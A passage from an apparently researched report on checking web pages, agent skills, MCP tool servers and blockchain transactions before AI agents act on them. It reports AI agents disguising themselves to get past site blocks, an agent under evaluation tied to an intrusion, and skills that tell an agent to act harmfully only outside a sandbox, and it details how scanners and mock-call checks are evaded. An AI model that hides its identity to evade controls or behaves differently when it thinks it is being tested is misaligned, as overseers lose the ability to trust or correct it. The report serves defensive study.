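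Some assistants may not visit the site. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that many chatbots seem to take their content from search engines' results. On a cloaked site, such an assistant would read the version prepared for the search engine's crawler. A first look is therefore better evidence if the agent uses the same browser, account and connection that it will later use to act. This removes accidental differences, but a site can still wait until the payment step to behave differently.

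### Whether agents should declare who they are

Zychlinski and SPLX both demonstrated agent-aware cloaking, but they give opposite advice. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details so that a hostile server can't tell them from human visitors. SPLX wants AI companies to authenticate their bots so that sites know who is visiting.

Site owners have good reasons to want agents to declare themselves, because they can then admit, refuse or charge each agent and ask its operator to explain what it did. Many owners now turn AI visitors away. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and that OpenAI's crawler read about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 14 for Google's. Most of that reading is not done by agents acting for a user, but a blanket block can stop those agents too.

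Websites that treat agents differently from people give AI companies a reason to disguise their agents. In December 2025, a researcher at DataDome, which sells bot detection, asked xAI's Grok to fetch a single page. PPC Land reports that the site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, and that none of the requests listed Grok as the source. Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent posed as human users to get past blocks.

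Even agents that identify themselves don't always follow a site's rules. Websites use a file called robots.txt to state what automated visitors may read, and Anthropic's fetcher was the only one Chen and colleagues saw request it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page.

Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to identify themselves would give attackers new opportunities to serve them tailored malicious content. Cryptographic signatures, which some companies now use to prove that a bot is genuine, don't solve this problem because they confirm the visitor's identity to the site but give the visitor no assurance about the page. A hostile site could even use the signatures to identify its targets more accurately.

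Disguise protects an agent less than it might seem to. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents' stealth modes often made them easier to detect, because the altered browser details didn't fit together. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence tested when they ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers could still recognise both. A disguise can therefore get past a site's legitimate controls without hiding the agent from a determined attacker. This evidence favours declaring an agent over disguising it, provided that the agent doesn't assume it will receive the same page as a person.

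Accountability may also be possible without constant disclosure. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent after it has caused harm. An authorised body places distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that content within a short period. The matching session identifies the account responsible.

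Chocron and colleagues point to a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic that it came from an OpenAI agent under evaluation. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations converged. The proposed method works only if the model company keeps logs and cooperates, and it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model privately.

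## Agent skills and tool servers that pass vetting and misbehave later

People usually vet a skill or tool server once, before installing it, whereas an agent can inspect a web page again on every visit. The agent then relies on that one check for as long as it keeps the software. The software may contain something harmful that the vetting missed, or it may change afterwards.

### How third-party software reaches an agent

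Most skills come from public marketplaces, where strangers upload them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) explains that a skill runs with the user's privileges once the agent loads it. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. This doesn't work for a skill, because a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, and any harmful commands among them carry the same authority as the rest.

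A tool server can be local, running on the user's machine, or remote. To install a local one, the user typically copies a block of settings into the agent's application. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most applications then start the server every time they open, without asking again. Some settings also fetch the newest version at each launch. For a remote server, the user adds only an address, and the operator can replace the program behind it at any time.

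King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* that modern agents have as much authority as a person typing commands into the user's account. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own powers, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent has logged in to. For example, a skill meant only to report the weather can access the user's email if the agent can.

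### When vetting can happen

A marketplace's first chance to stop a malicious skill or server is to refuse the upload. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a test server to three large MCP platforms, and all three accepted it. The server contained no working malicious function, and its documentation disclosed this. The test therefore shows that strangers could publish easily, but not that the platforms would have missed real malware.

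The user can also check the software when installing it, by reading about it or running a scanner. Song and colleagues asked 20 people to choose servers from a simulated marketplace of eight harmless and four malicious ones, and the participants had trouble telling them apart.

Later checks can use evidence of what the software does. Before a real call, an agent can try a tool with invented data. During the call, the operating system can confine the tool and record its actions. Afterwards, an auditor can study the record, which may help prevent further thefts after the first.

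### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented attack on a skill marketplace took place on ClawHub, which distributes skills for the OpenClaw agent. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February 2026. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its report, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), found that 341 (12%) were malicious and that 335 of these appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, just under 8%.

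The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools. Their documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section listed another program that the user had to install first. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

These skills did little to evade vetting, because there was hardly any. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. The instruction to install the extra program was in plain view, and a careful reader could have questioned it. Koi describes no skill in the campaign that recognised a sandbox or waited for approval before turning malicious.

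The attackers did try to hide the data-stealing program itself. They stored it on other sites, so a scanner that read only the skill would have found a link but no malware. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. Unit 42 adds that the Mac instructions sent users through an intermediate web page, which let the attackers replace the program without changing the published skill.

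Two of the six malicious skills outside the campaign were better hidden. They contained working code for searching a betting market and a buried command that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A tester who only installed the skill, without running a search, would have seen nothing wrong.

After the discovery, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two repeated the ClawHavoc "prerequisite" trick almost exactly. Until mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit showed one as passed and gave no verdict on the other.

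Another of the five is closer to a skill that changes after approval. It gave advice on banks and brokers, and fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time someone used it. The agent then recommended those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without submitting a new version for review, although Unit 42 doesn't say whether it did.

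We can't tell from these five cases how often the screening failed, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills the screening stopped. Etteib and colleagues searched more widely than Koi, scanning about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces, including ClawHub. They confirmed 131 as malicious, or roughly 0.1%, compared with Koi's 12%. Of the 131, 82 posed as harmless tools. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers set their detector to avoid false alarms and looked mainly for harmful instructions, not harmful code.

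### Reading a skill or running it

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners that only read a skill's files often miss malicious skills when the files are disguised without changing the skill's behaviour. Such scanners can also raise many false alarms, because legitimate skills download software and use passwords too. In a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a Cisco scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones.

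Truong-Le and colleagues then measured how much it helps to run the skill. They gave the same system of language models different evidence about each of the 140 skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and a sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, a sandbox record and static scan results | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85. This score combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The sandbox blocked harmful actions and recorded what the skill had requested, and the requests alone often revealed the intent.

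Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run does not show that a skill is safe. An agent chooses which parts of the skill to try, so another run may produce different evidence. Dormant harm may also leave no trace. Their false-alarm figure is uncertain because they did not independently check most of the skills they counted as harmless.

### An auditor that follows decoy secrets

Ji and colleagues built an auditor called SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by its effects. It installs the skill in a sandbox and has an ordinary coding agent use it. When the agent or one of its programs opens a sensitive file, such as a private login key, the sandbox supplies a unique decoy marker instead of the file's contents. The auditor can then trace where the supposed secret goes.

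A program may compress or encrypt the marker before sending it, so the marker's text no longer appears in the network traffic. SkillDetonate therefore records which processes read and write which files instead of relying on finding the text. Once a process has read a marked file, it treats everything that process writes afterwards as marked, and the label passes from file to file until it reaches the network.

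The agent itself can also carry the secret, by reading a key and later typing it into a command. Tracing information through a language model is normally very hard, but here the model has seen only the marker in place of the real key. If the marker appears in something the agent writes, it must have come from the sensitive file.

SkillDetonate bases its verdict on two rules about what it observes and does not use the agent's own opinion of the skill. Marked data must not reach a network address outside an approved list, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

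Some skills also write new instruction files while they run, so a scan of the original files misses them. SkillDetonate watches for these files and has the agent follow them in the same session.

The main benchmark contained 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate detected 97% of these 450 versions and wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless skills (2%). Turning off secret tracing hardly changed detection but raised false alarms to 16%, because many harmless skills open a sensitive file or contact a server. Removing the step that follows new instructions cut detection of skills that unpack themselves at run time from 95% to 30%.

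SkillDetonate also caught 87% of 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces, again tested in three forms. The set started with 703 skills, but 81 were removed because their harm could not be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the 622 skills in their original form, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate, so reading the files is still a useful first step. It is also faster, at 21 seconds per skill compared with 153.

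Whether a 2% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how many skills are malicious. If p is the malicious share, then the share of flagged skills that are truly malicious is

0.87p / (0.87p + 0.02(1 − p))

If 12% of skills were malicious, as on ClawHub in early February, about 86% of alarms would be correct. Only about 4% would be correct at the 0.1% rate found in the wider scan, and reviewers would have to clear about 23 harmless skills for each malicious one flagged.

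For most of the missed wild skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no harm to observe. Other skills needed a server that had since gone offline, or an account or access key that the sandbox didn't have. A few ran past the 15-minute limit.

Ji and colleagues don't consider any of these a flaw in SkillDetonate's design, but all of them matter to someone who relies on its verdict. A skill that the auditor's agent refused to follow may reach a user whose agent follows it, and that user is likely to have the accounts that the sandbox lacked.

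### Skills that behave well in a sandbox

A skill may also hide its harmful behavior when it is in a sandbox, as evasive malware does. Ji and colleagues discuss this as a limit of their method. The skill doesn't need code to do this, because its text can tell the agent to consider whether it is in a sandbox and to take the harmful steps only if it concludes that it isn't. The text might also persuade the agent to stop early or leave out the harmful part.

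The agent's own reasoning then becomes part of the decision, which makes the problem harder than with malware. Forced execution can't be applied directly, because a model's judgement has no fixed branch to force and may differ between runs. Models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, so an agent might also suspect a sandbox without any prompting from the skill.

The 97% and 87% detection rates do not cover skills that recognise a sandbox, because the disguises changed how the skills looked to a scanner, not how they behaved when run. The paper's analysis of the missed wild skills has no category for skills that recognised the sandbox. A few could be among those whose instructions the agent did not follow, but the paper doesn't identify any.

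Ji and colleagues suggest testing skills with agents that follow every instruction in a skill (the counterpart of forced execution), more realistic and varied sandboxes, imitations of outside services, and repeated runs with different prompts. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not solve it. For now, sandbox-aware skills are a risk that researchers warn about, and none of the ClawHub skills that Koi and Unit 42 describe worked this way.

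### Tool servers that change after approval

A server can also be harmless when vetted and become harmful later, which is known as a rug pull. Song and colleagues explain that MCP servers send descriptions of their tools at installation, but the protocol does not forbid changing them afterwards. The risk is greater when the application downloads the server again at each launch, because the user receives the altered version without doing anything. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that current applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

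Kraishan (2026) surveyed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry for *Same Name, Different Server*. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were just rewritten descriptions. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan does not call these moves malicious and expects most to be routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can tell a routine move from a takeover.

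The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not detect changes to what the tools do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared tools across versions and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original ones. An alert on every change would therefore mostly flag ordinary maintenance, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

Comparing descriptions can also miss changes in behaviour. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a legitimate database tool. One version let a certain call alter the database even in read-only mode, while a later version refused the same call. The paper concludes that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

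*ProbeID* (2026) tests behaviour instead. It records a tool's answers to test calls when the user first admits the tool, then repeats the calls later and compares the answers. In a simulated rug pull, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it rejected only three of seven changes made through the registry. For three of the four it accepted, it had just one recorded test call, too few to distinguish a real change from normal variation. Keeping a local server on an approved version avoids some of this uncertainty, but the operator of a remote server can still change its program.

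### Mock calls, isolation and review

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines checks before, during and after a tool's use. Before the first real call, the agent's model generates inputs that fit the tool's description, normally four sets per tool, and sends them to the server. A language model then judges whether each reply is malicious or inconsistent with the description. If too many replies fail, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model judges the server on all the results together.

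During a real call, MCPShield runs the server in an isolated environment where it can use only certain files and network addresses. MCPShield blocks anything outside those limits and has a model review the recorded actions for suspicious behaviour within them. After several calls, it also compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour, and rejects the server if the difference looks harmful.

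Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield in the laboratory on 76 malicious servers from six groups of attacks, with six models. On average, agents resisted 10.05% of the attacks without MCPShield and 95.30% with it.

Rug pulls gave the weakest result of the six groups. Unprotected agents resisted none of them. With MCPShield, agents resisted about 90% on average, ranging from 79% with Kimi-K2 to 98% with DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows at which stage MCPShield stopped the rug pulls and how often it rejected harmless servers.

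| Model | Stopped before use | Stopped during use | Stopped by later review | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 54% | 27% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 58% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 46% | 18% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 22% | 44% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 45% | 25% | 29% |

Mock calls stopped only about a quarter of the rug pulls on average, which is unsurprising because these servers behave well at first. Some of those early successes may have been luck. With Qwen3, MCPShield rejected harmless servers slightly more often (29%) than it rejected rug-pull servers before use (24%), so its early rejections aren't evidence that it had detected the attack. The false-alarm rates are also rough, since they appear to come from only about 17 harmless servers, judging by the percentages.

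The timing of the simulated attacks also favoured the later stages. The researchers describe a typical server as turning malicious between its fifth and fifteenth call, and each test lasted up to 15 calls. A real server could behave well for months, and the experiment doesn't show how MCPShield would perform over that long.

Zhou and colleagues write that each mock call goes to the server "with a mock context flag". They don't explain what the flag looks like or say whether a server can read it. But they describe one test server that performs covert file operations and makes outgoing connections only "under non-mock execution". This would work only if the server, or the test software around it, could distinguish the two kinds of call. The most natural reading is that servers can see the flag, in which case the checker itself gives them a way to detect mock calls.

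A visible flag could, for example, tell an honest payment server not to move real money during a test, although the paper doesn't give this as the reason for the flag. A probe without a flag would be harder to recognise but might have real effects.

MCPShield stopped every attack in the group that included this server, with all six models. Mock calls accounted for about two-thirds of this success and isolation during real use for the rest. But the server also added text to its replies to influence the checker, and a mock call could reveal that text even if the covert actions stayed switched off. The detections during mock calls therefore don't show that such calls can expose a server that behaves perfectly whenever the flag is present.

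Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a server can pass the mock calls and do harm only in a real one, and they propose isolation as the answer. Isolation works best when the server runs on the user's machine, which is the paper's main focus. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, where the user cannot confine it or record what it does. The researchers recommend using other safeguards alongside MCPShield, especially for remote servers, and leave stronger resistance to attackers who adapt to it for future work.

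### Auditing a finished session

King and colleagues studied what an auditor can learn after an agent has finished its work. They recorded 4,047 laboratory sessions, some with tampered tool servers or poisoned files. For each session, they kept the agent's conversation and tool descriptions, along with a low-level record of what the tools did to files, processes and the network. Detectors that used both kinds of evidence generally did better than those using only one, because each kind revealed attacks that the other did not.

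Even this fuller record was less useful when the malicious content had not yet done anything. The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a harmless one. The scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.18 when the malicious sessions included those in which the poisoned content had shown no effect. An auditor who judges servers by their behaviour can easily pass a tampered one that has so far behaved normally, and the agent will go on using it.

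## How much a clean rehearsal proves

A clean rehearsal, like a tool server's good record, is evidence of safety, not proof. The more often a hostile environment would also produce a clean rehearsal, the weaker that evidence is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent encounters 10,000 contracts, 100 of which are hostile. It runs a check that catches 95% of ordinary hostile contracts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The contracts that pass include 5 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,702 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A contract that passes therefore has a 5 in 9,707 chance of being hostile, or about 0.05%, down from 1% before the check.

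In general, if h is the share of contracts that are hostile, m the share of hostile contracts that the check misses, and f the share of harmless contracts that it flags, then

risk after a clean result = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

Now suppose that half of the hostile contracts detect the rehearsal and always pass. These 50 pass along with 5% of the other 50, so m rises from 0.05 to 0.525. The risk after a clean result is then about 0.54%, roughly half what it was before the check, though the agent estimates that the check has cut it by a factor of about 20.

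Half is a deliberately high figure. About 13% of the trap tokens that Cernera and colleagues studied passed a quick test because their traps took effect only later. If 13% of the hostile contracts in the example always passed, the risk after a clean result would be 0.18%. Roughly 17 hostile contracts would pass, and 13 of them would be ones that always do, so making the check better at catching ordinary hostile contracts would hardly help.

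A developer who tests a check only on ordinary hostile samples won't discover the problem. The invented rates are close to those Ji and colleagues report for SkillDetonate, and their reported rates exclude sandbox-aware skills.

### Repeating and varying the rehearsal

Repeating the same rehearsal catches more of the ordinary hostile contracts, but none of those that recognise it. In the best case, each run makes its mistakes independently, so an ordinary hostile contract has a 0.05³ chance, or about 1 in 8,000, of passing three runs. The 50 contracts that recognise the rehearsal pass all three, so the risk after three clean results is still 0.53%.

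A different rehearsal can do more. Suppose the second one catches half of the contracts that recognised the first, and is otherwise no better.

| Rehearsals | Hostile contracts that pass (of 100) | Harmless contracts that pass (of 9,900) | Risk after clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 52.5 | 9,702 | 0.54% |
| The same one three times | 50.0 | 9,318 | 0.53% |
| Two different ones | 25.1 | 9,508 | 0.26% |

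Repeating the rehearsal many more times would slightly increase the risk, because each run wrongly flags a few more harmless contracts while the 50 hostile ones keep passing. After ten runs, 0.61% of the contracts that still look clean would be hostile.

A second rehearsal helps only if it differs in whatever the contract responds to. If a contract responds to a made-up block value, a second simulator that uses the same value adds nothing. For the tokens that blocked only later sales, the relevant difference was a pause of up to ten seconds before selling. Disarm's four sandboxes had the same limitation. If the owner plans to change a contract after the check, every rehearsal beforehand will be clean, however much the rehearsals vary.

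Repetition does help when a rehearsal fails by chance. *TxT*, the 2023 system for testing Ethereum transactions, discards a test if somebody else uses the contract before the user has finished. If a single test survives long enough with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, three attempts give 87.5%. This works because other people's transactions are unrelated to the test, whereas a contract that can detect the test will detect it every time.

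### When a rehearsal amounts to proof

A rehearsal shows what the live run will do if execution is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and if everything the code reads is sure to stay the same until then. The agent then doesn't have to assume that the contract's author is honest.

TxT tries to identify these cases. Its developers went through the 145 instructions then available to Ethereum contracts and found eight whose results can vary even when nobody has used the contract between runs, such as those that read the time or the balance of an unrelated account. If a test run uses none of the eight, TxT labels the transaction deterministic. According to the paper's main theorem, a deterministic transaction will follow the same path through the code as the test did if the user repeats it unchanged before somebody else sends a transaction to the same contract.

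A contract that recognises a simulation from a made-up block value has to read that value, so TxT would not guarantee the result. Of 1.3 billion past transactions, 86.27% were deterministic. The paper's headline figure of 96.5% also includes transactions for which TxT can only warn of a possible weakness.

The guarantee is narrower than the theorem suggests, because TxT monitors only transactions addressed to the contract the user calls. If that contract gets a price from a second contract, somebody can change the price there without making the test expire. A test can also expire after the user has submitted the real transaction but before it takes effect. In that case, the developers suggest an emergency cancellation, which works only if it reaches the network in time.

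So TxT proves that the result will be the same if nothing relevant changes first, but on a busy blockchain something often does. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) reran transactions from September 2025 on earlier states of Ethereum and of Base, a faster network built on top of it. They compared the values each transaction stored in the rerun and in the live run, wherever both runs wrote to the same place.

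Even when the rerun started from the state just before the transaction's block, only 78.5% of these values matched on average on Ethereum and 67.8% on Base. When it started from a state about a minute older, the Ethereum average was 65.3%. Most of the mismatches are probably harmless. Heimbach and Babel explain that values differ because transactions depend on changing quantities such as prices and trading pool balances. The averages exclude simple payments, which store nothing in a contract.

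Transactions look more stable in a different experiment. Droll (2025), in *Permuting Transactions in Ethereum Blocks*, shuffled the transactions within more than 335,000 blocks, usually 1,000 times per block. Only 6% of transactions varied in how much gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, they used. This figure roughly indicates how many transactions depend on their position in the block, but it is probably an underestimate, because a trade can take the same steps at a worse price.

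### Outcomes that nobody can reorder

An agent rarely needs every stored value to match its preview. It may only need the part of the result it cares about to be safe from change by others. In *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance*, Holler, Dübler and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is true, even if an attacker controls the order of transactions in a block.

The definition compares two attackers. The first sees the pending transactions and then arranges the block. The second has to choose its own transactions in advance and leave gaps for pending ones it hasn't seen. The user is safe if the second attacker can achieve everything the first can, because seeing the user's transaction then gives no advantage.

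One example is a contract that sells tokens and charges a fee. If the owner could change the fee at any time, they could see a purchase coming and raise the fee just before it. So the contract makes the owner announce a new fee k blocks in advance, where k is the longest a transaction is assumed to wait before entering a block. Buyers will pay the fee they saw if they first check that no announced change can take effect within that period. Without this check, they may pay more, so safety depends on how people use the contract as well as on its code.

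TxT would treat a test of this purchase as expired as soon as anyone else bought a token, even though another purchase doesn't affect the fee. Holler and colleagues' algorithm instead finds the stored values that the result depends on and adds conditions under which nobody else can change them during the waiting period. It then does the same for the values that those conditions depend on. The researchers proved that users who keep to the final conditions are safe from reordering if the underlying analysis of the contract's code is correct.

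In tests on 22 contracts that developers had repaired after an audit, the prototype produced usable conditions for 13. Two of the others were still open to attack, so no usable condition could exist for them. The prototype failed to find one for the remaining seven, in four cases because its analysis of the code was too cautious.

A predictable outcome can still be bad. For example, a contract that always keeps the buyer's money may be perfectly resistant to reordering. The agent still needs a simulation to learn the outcome, and can then use the conditions to determine whether that outcome will hold.

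Neither method works for a website or a remote tool server. The checker sees the replies but not the program that produces them or the data that program reads, so it can't establish that either stays the same. Even a hundred honest replies don't guarantee that the next one will be honest. With software on its own machine, the agent can at least keep an exact copy and control some of the inputs.

### What the undecidability result rules out

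Even a checker that can read all of a program's code can't be perfect. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed this for viruses, meaning programs that infect other programs. If a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". Either verdict would then be wrong, because the program infects nothing if it is judged a virus and spreads if it isn't, so no such detector can exist.

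Selçuk, Orhan and Batur mention in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that this argument has a small gap, because it fails if the detector is itself a virus. Cohen later gave a formal proof that relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. The construction redirects any program's changes to a temporary copy of the files, so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final step that does infect something. The combined program is a virus if the original finishes and harmless if it runs forever, so deciding whether it is a virus also decides whether the original finishes.

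The proof shows that no detector can accept every possible program, always finish, and always be right. Similar proofs apply to almost any question about what a program will do, including whether it contains harmful behaviour that appears only under some trigger, such as a live run.

Running the program for longer doesn't get around the result, because however many steps the checker simulates, some program will wait longer than that. Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a checker could check every possible state of a machine. But Evans points out that even 16 kilobytes of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the known universe.

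The result still allows a detector to be right about nearly all the programs it checks in practice. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a tool that found the hidden trigger in every real malware sample its developers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes. They add that several of the impossible problems become solvable if the program's time or memory is limited, although the solution may be too slow to use.

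Ethereum has such a limit, because every transaction stops when it runs out of gas. A simulator can always run a single transaction to the end, so Cohen's result doesn't rule out previewing it. Previewing is still difficult because the wallet doesn't have all the inputs.

A checker can also avoid every miss by refusing any program it can't verify, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. Cohen already proposed accepting false alarms and some misses as a practical way to catch many viruses. Wallets that hide a preview when the result depends on an unpredictable value apply the same principle.

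TxT could not guarantee the result for 13.73% of transactions. Suppose the agent in the invented example refuses every contract it can't verify, including all 50 that recognise the rehearsal and 13.73% of the harmless ones that would otherwise have passed. The risk after a clean result falls from 0.54% to 0.03%, but the agent turns away about 1,330 more harmless contracts. Some of those refusals would be unnecessary. TxT's developers found that many contracts read the block number only for a comparison that, after a certain date, always has the same result.

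### When a weak check raises the loss

The example so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way with or without a check, but a clean result may lead it to commit more money. Suppose that without a check the agent would put $100 into each of the 10,000 contracts and lose all of it in the 100 hostile ones, for a total loss of $10,000. With the weak check and the same stake, an average of 52.5 hostile contracts get through and the loss falls to $5,250, so even a weak check is worth having.

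But suppose the agent believes the check catches 95% of all hostile contracts, and therefore puts $1,000 into each contract that passes. It expects five hostile contracts to get through, for a loss of $5,000. It actually loses $52,500, more than five times what it would have lost with no check.

The check lowers the expected loss only if

new stake / old stake < 1 / m

where m is again the share of hostile contracts that the check misses. The agent believes that m is 0.05, which would let it safely raise its stake up to 20 times. The true value is 0.525, so any stake above about $190 makes the loss larger than it was without the check.

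A larger loss can still be worth accepting, since the agent also puts more money into harmless contracts. In this example, the $1,000 stake pays off if the harmless contracts return more than about 0.5% each. But the agent can't judge this properly because it underestimates its losses by a factor of ten.

Access can also be at stake. An agent might let a tool read its owner's email only after the tool passes vetting. A hostile tool that passes can then do more damage than if the agent had never trusted the vetting.

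The share of hostile contracts that can detect a check may also grow as their developers learn how it works. If all 100 detected it, all 100 would pass, along with 9,702 harmless ones. The risk after a clean result would then be 1.02%, slightly higher than with no check, and an agent that still put $1,000 into each contract that passed would lose $100,000.

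## Limits enforced when the action happens

A spending cap limits an agent's losses even if every rehearsal misled it. In the invented example of 10,000 contracts, an agent that trusted a weak check put $1,000 into each contract that passed, and lost $52,500. If its wallet had capped total spending at $5,000, it could have lost no more than that, however many hostile contracts detected the check. But the agent could then have used only five contracts, most of them probably harmless.

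Other limits enforced during the live run have a similar tradeoff. They can work even if the environment behaved differently during rehearsal, but they block or delay some useful actions, and each covers only certain kinds of harm.

### A swap with a minimum output

A post-condition is a requirement on the result of an action. If the result doesn't meet it, the action is cancelled. This suits blockchains because a transaction can take effect completely or not at all, so a failed check at the end can undo all the transaction's earlier steps.

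Suppose an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH in a pool that holds 1,000,000 USDC and 500 WETH. Under the pricing rule for such pools, and ignoring the exchange's fee, the preview shows that the agent will receive

500 × 10,000 / (1,000,000 + 10,000) = 4.950 WETH

The agent will accept up to 1% less than it expects, so it signs the swap with a minimum output of 4.901 WETH. Before the swap runs, another trader spends 20,000 USDC in the same pool. The agent would now get only 4.759 WETH, so the swap cancels and the agent keeps its 10,000 USDC, minus the network fee.

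If the other trader had spent only 4,000 USDC, the agent would have received 4.911 WETH and the swap would have gone through. The minimum therefore allows some manipulation but limits the loss to 1%, or about $100 here. A stricter minimum would reduce that loss but also cancel more swaps when the price moves by chance.

Many exchanges enforce a minimum in their own contracts. *EIP-draft*, a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, objects that such protections are specific to each application. They are also useless against a hostile contract, which can ignore its own limits, so the check has to run in code that the attacker doesn't control.

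Ghosh enforces the limits in the agent's wallet, which is itself a smart contract. The wallet records its balances, makes the calls the agent asked for, and cancels all of them if the new balances break a limit. The limits come from a simulation. No more may leave the wallet than the simulation showed, at least 99% of the simulated income must arrive, and no other asset on the wallet's list may decrease.

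Before the agent signs, a solver (a program that proves logical statements) must show that every result within these bounds would satisfy the owner's spending policy. If the 1% tolerance would allow a violation, the guard repeats the check with no tolerance. If the proof still fails, the guard refuses the transaction.

With this design, a false simulation usually leads to a cancelled transaction rather than a theft. In Zengo's demonstration, the preview showed 0.016 WETH coming in, but the contract sent nothing. The wallet would have required at least 0.01584 WETH, so the payment would have been cancelled. The "Claim" theft would have failed too, because the preview showed no money leaving the wallet.

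### Assertions on Solana

Lighthouse is a Solana program that provides assertions, ready-made checks that a wallet can add to a transaction. In an example from its documentation, a simulation shows a token balance falling from 100 to 90, so the wallet adds an assertion that the balance must be 90 at the end. If the transaction empties the account instead, the assertion fails, which makes the whole transaction fail.

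The wallet maker Phantom adopted Lighthouse to counter falsified previews. Berger's *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol* describes how the wallet adds "Guard Instructions" that stop a transaction if its result differs materially from the preview. These instructions should defeat the Solana drainers that reversed the direction of a payment after the victim had signed, because they are part of the signed transaction.

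Berger gives no figures for thefts prevented or honest transactions cancelled. Other public evidence includes laboratory demonstrations, such as one in which QuickNode, a company that runs blockchain servers, tries a draining transaction with and without an assertion. Berger writes that the security company OtterSec audited Lighthouse, but the program is marked as unaudited in a notice in its code repository. The notice may be out of date.

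The protection has drawbacks for honest applications. Phantom warns developers that assertions can make an otherwise successful transaction fail, for example because a token balance differs from the expected one. Assertions also take up space in the transaction, which Solana long capped at 1,232 bytes. Helius, another infrastructure company, describes a new format that raises the cap to 4,096 bytes.

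A wallet can't add an assertion to a transaction that somebody else has already signed, because the change would invalidate that signature. In *Domain and transaction warnings*, Phantom asks developers to use one signer or let Phantom sign first. If the wallet can't safely predict the outcome, it warns the user. Lighthouse's documentation suggests sending the signed transaction in a bundle with a second one that contains the assertion, so that the bundle fails if the assertion fails.

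### Assertions built into the network

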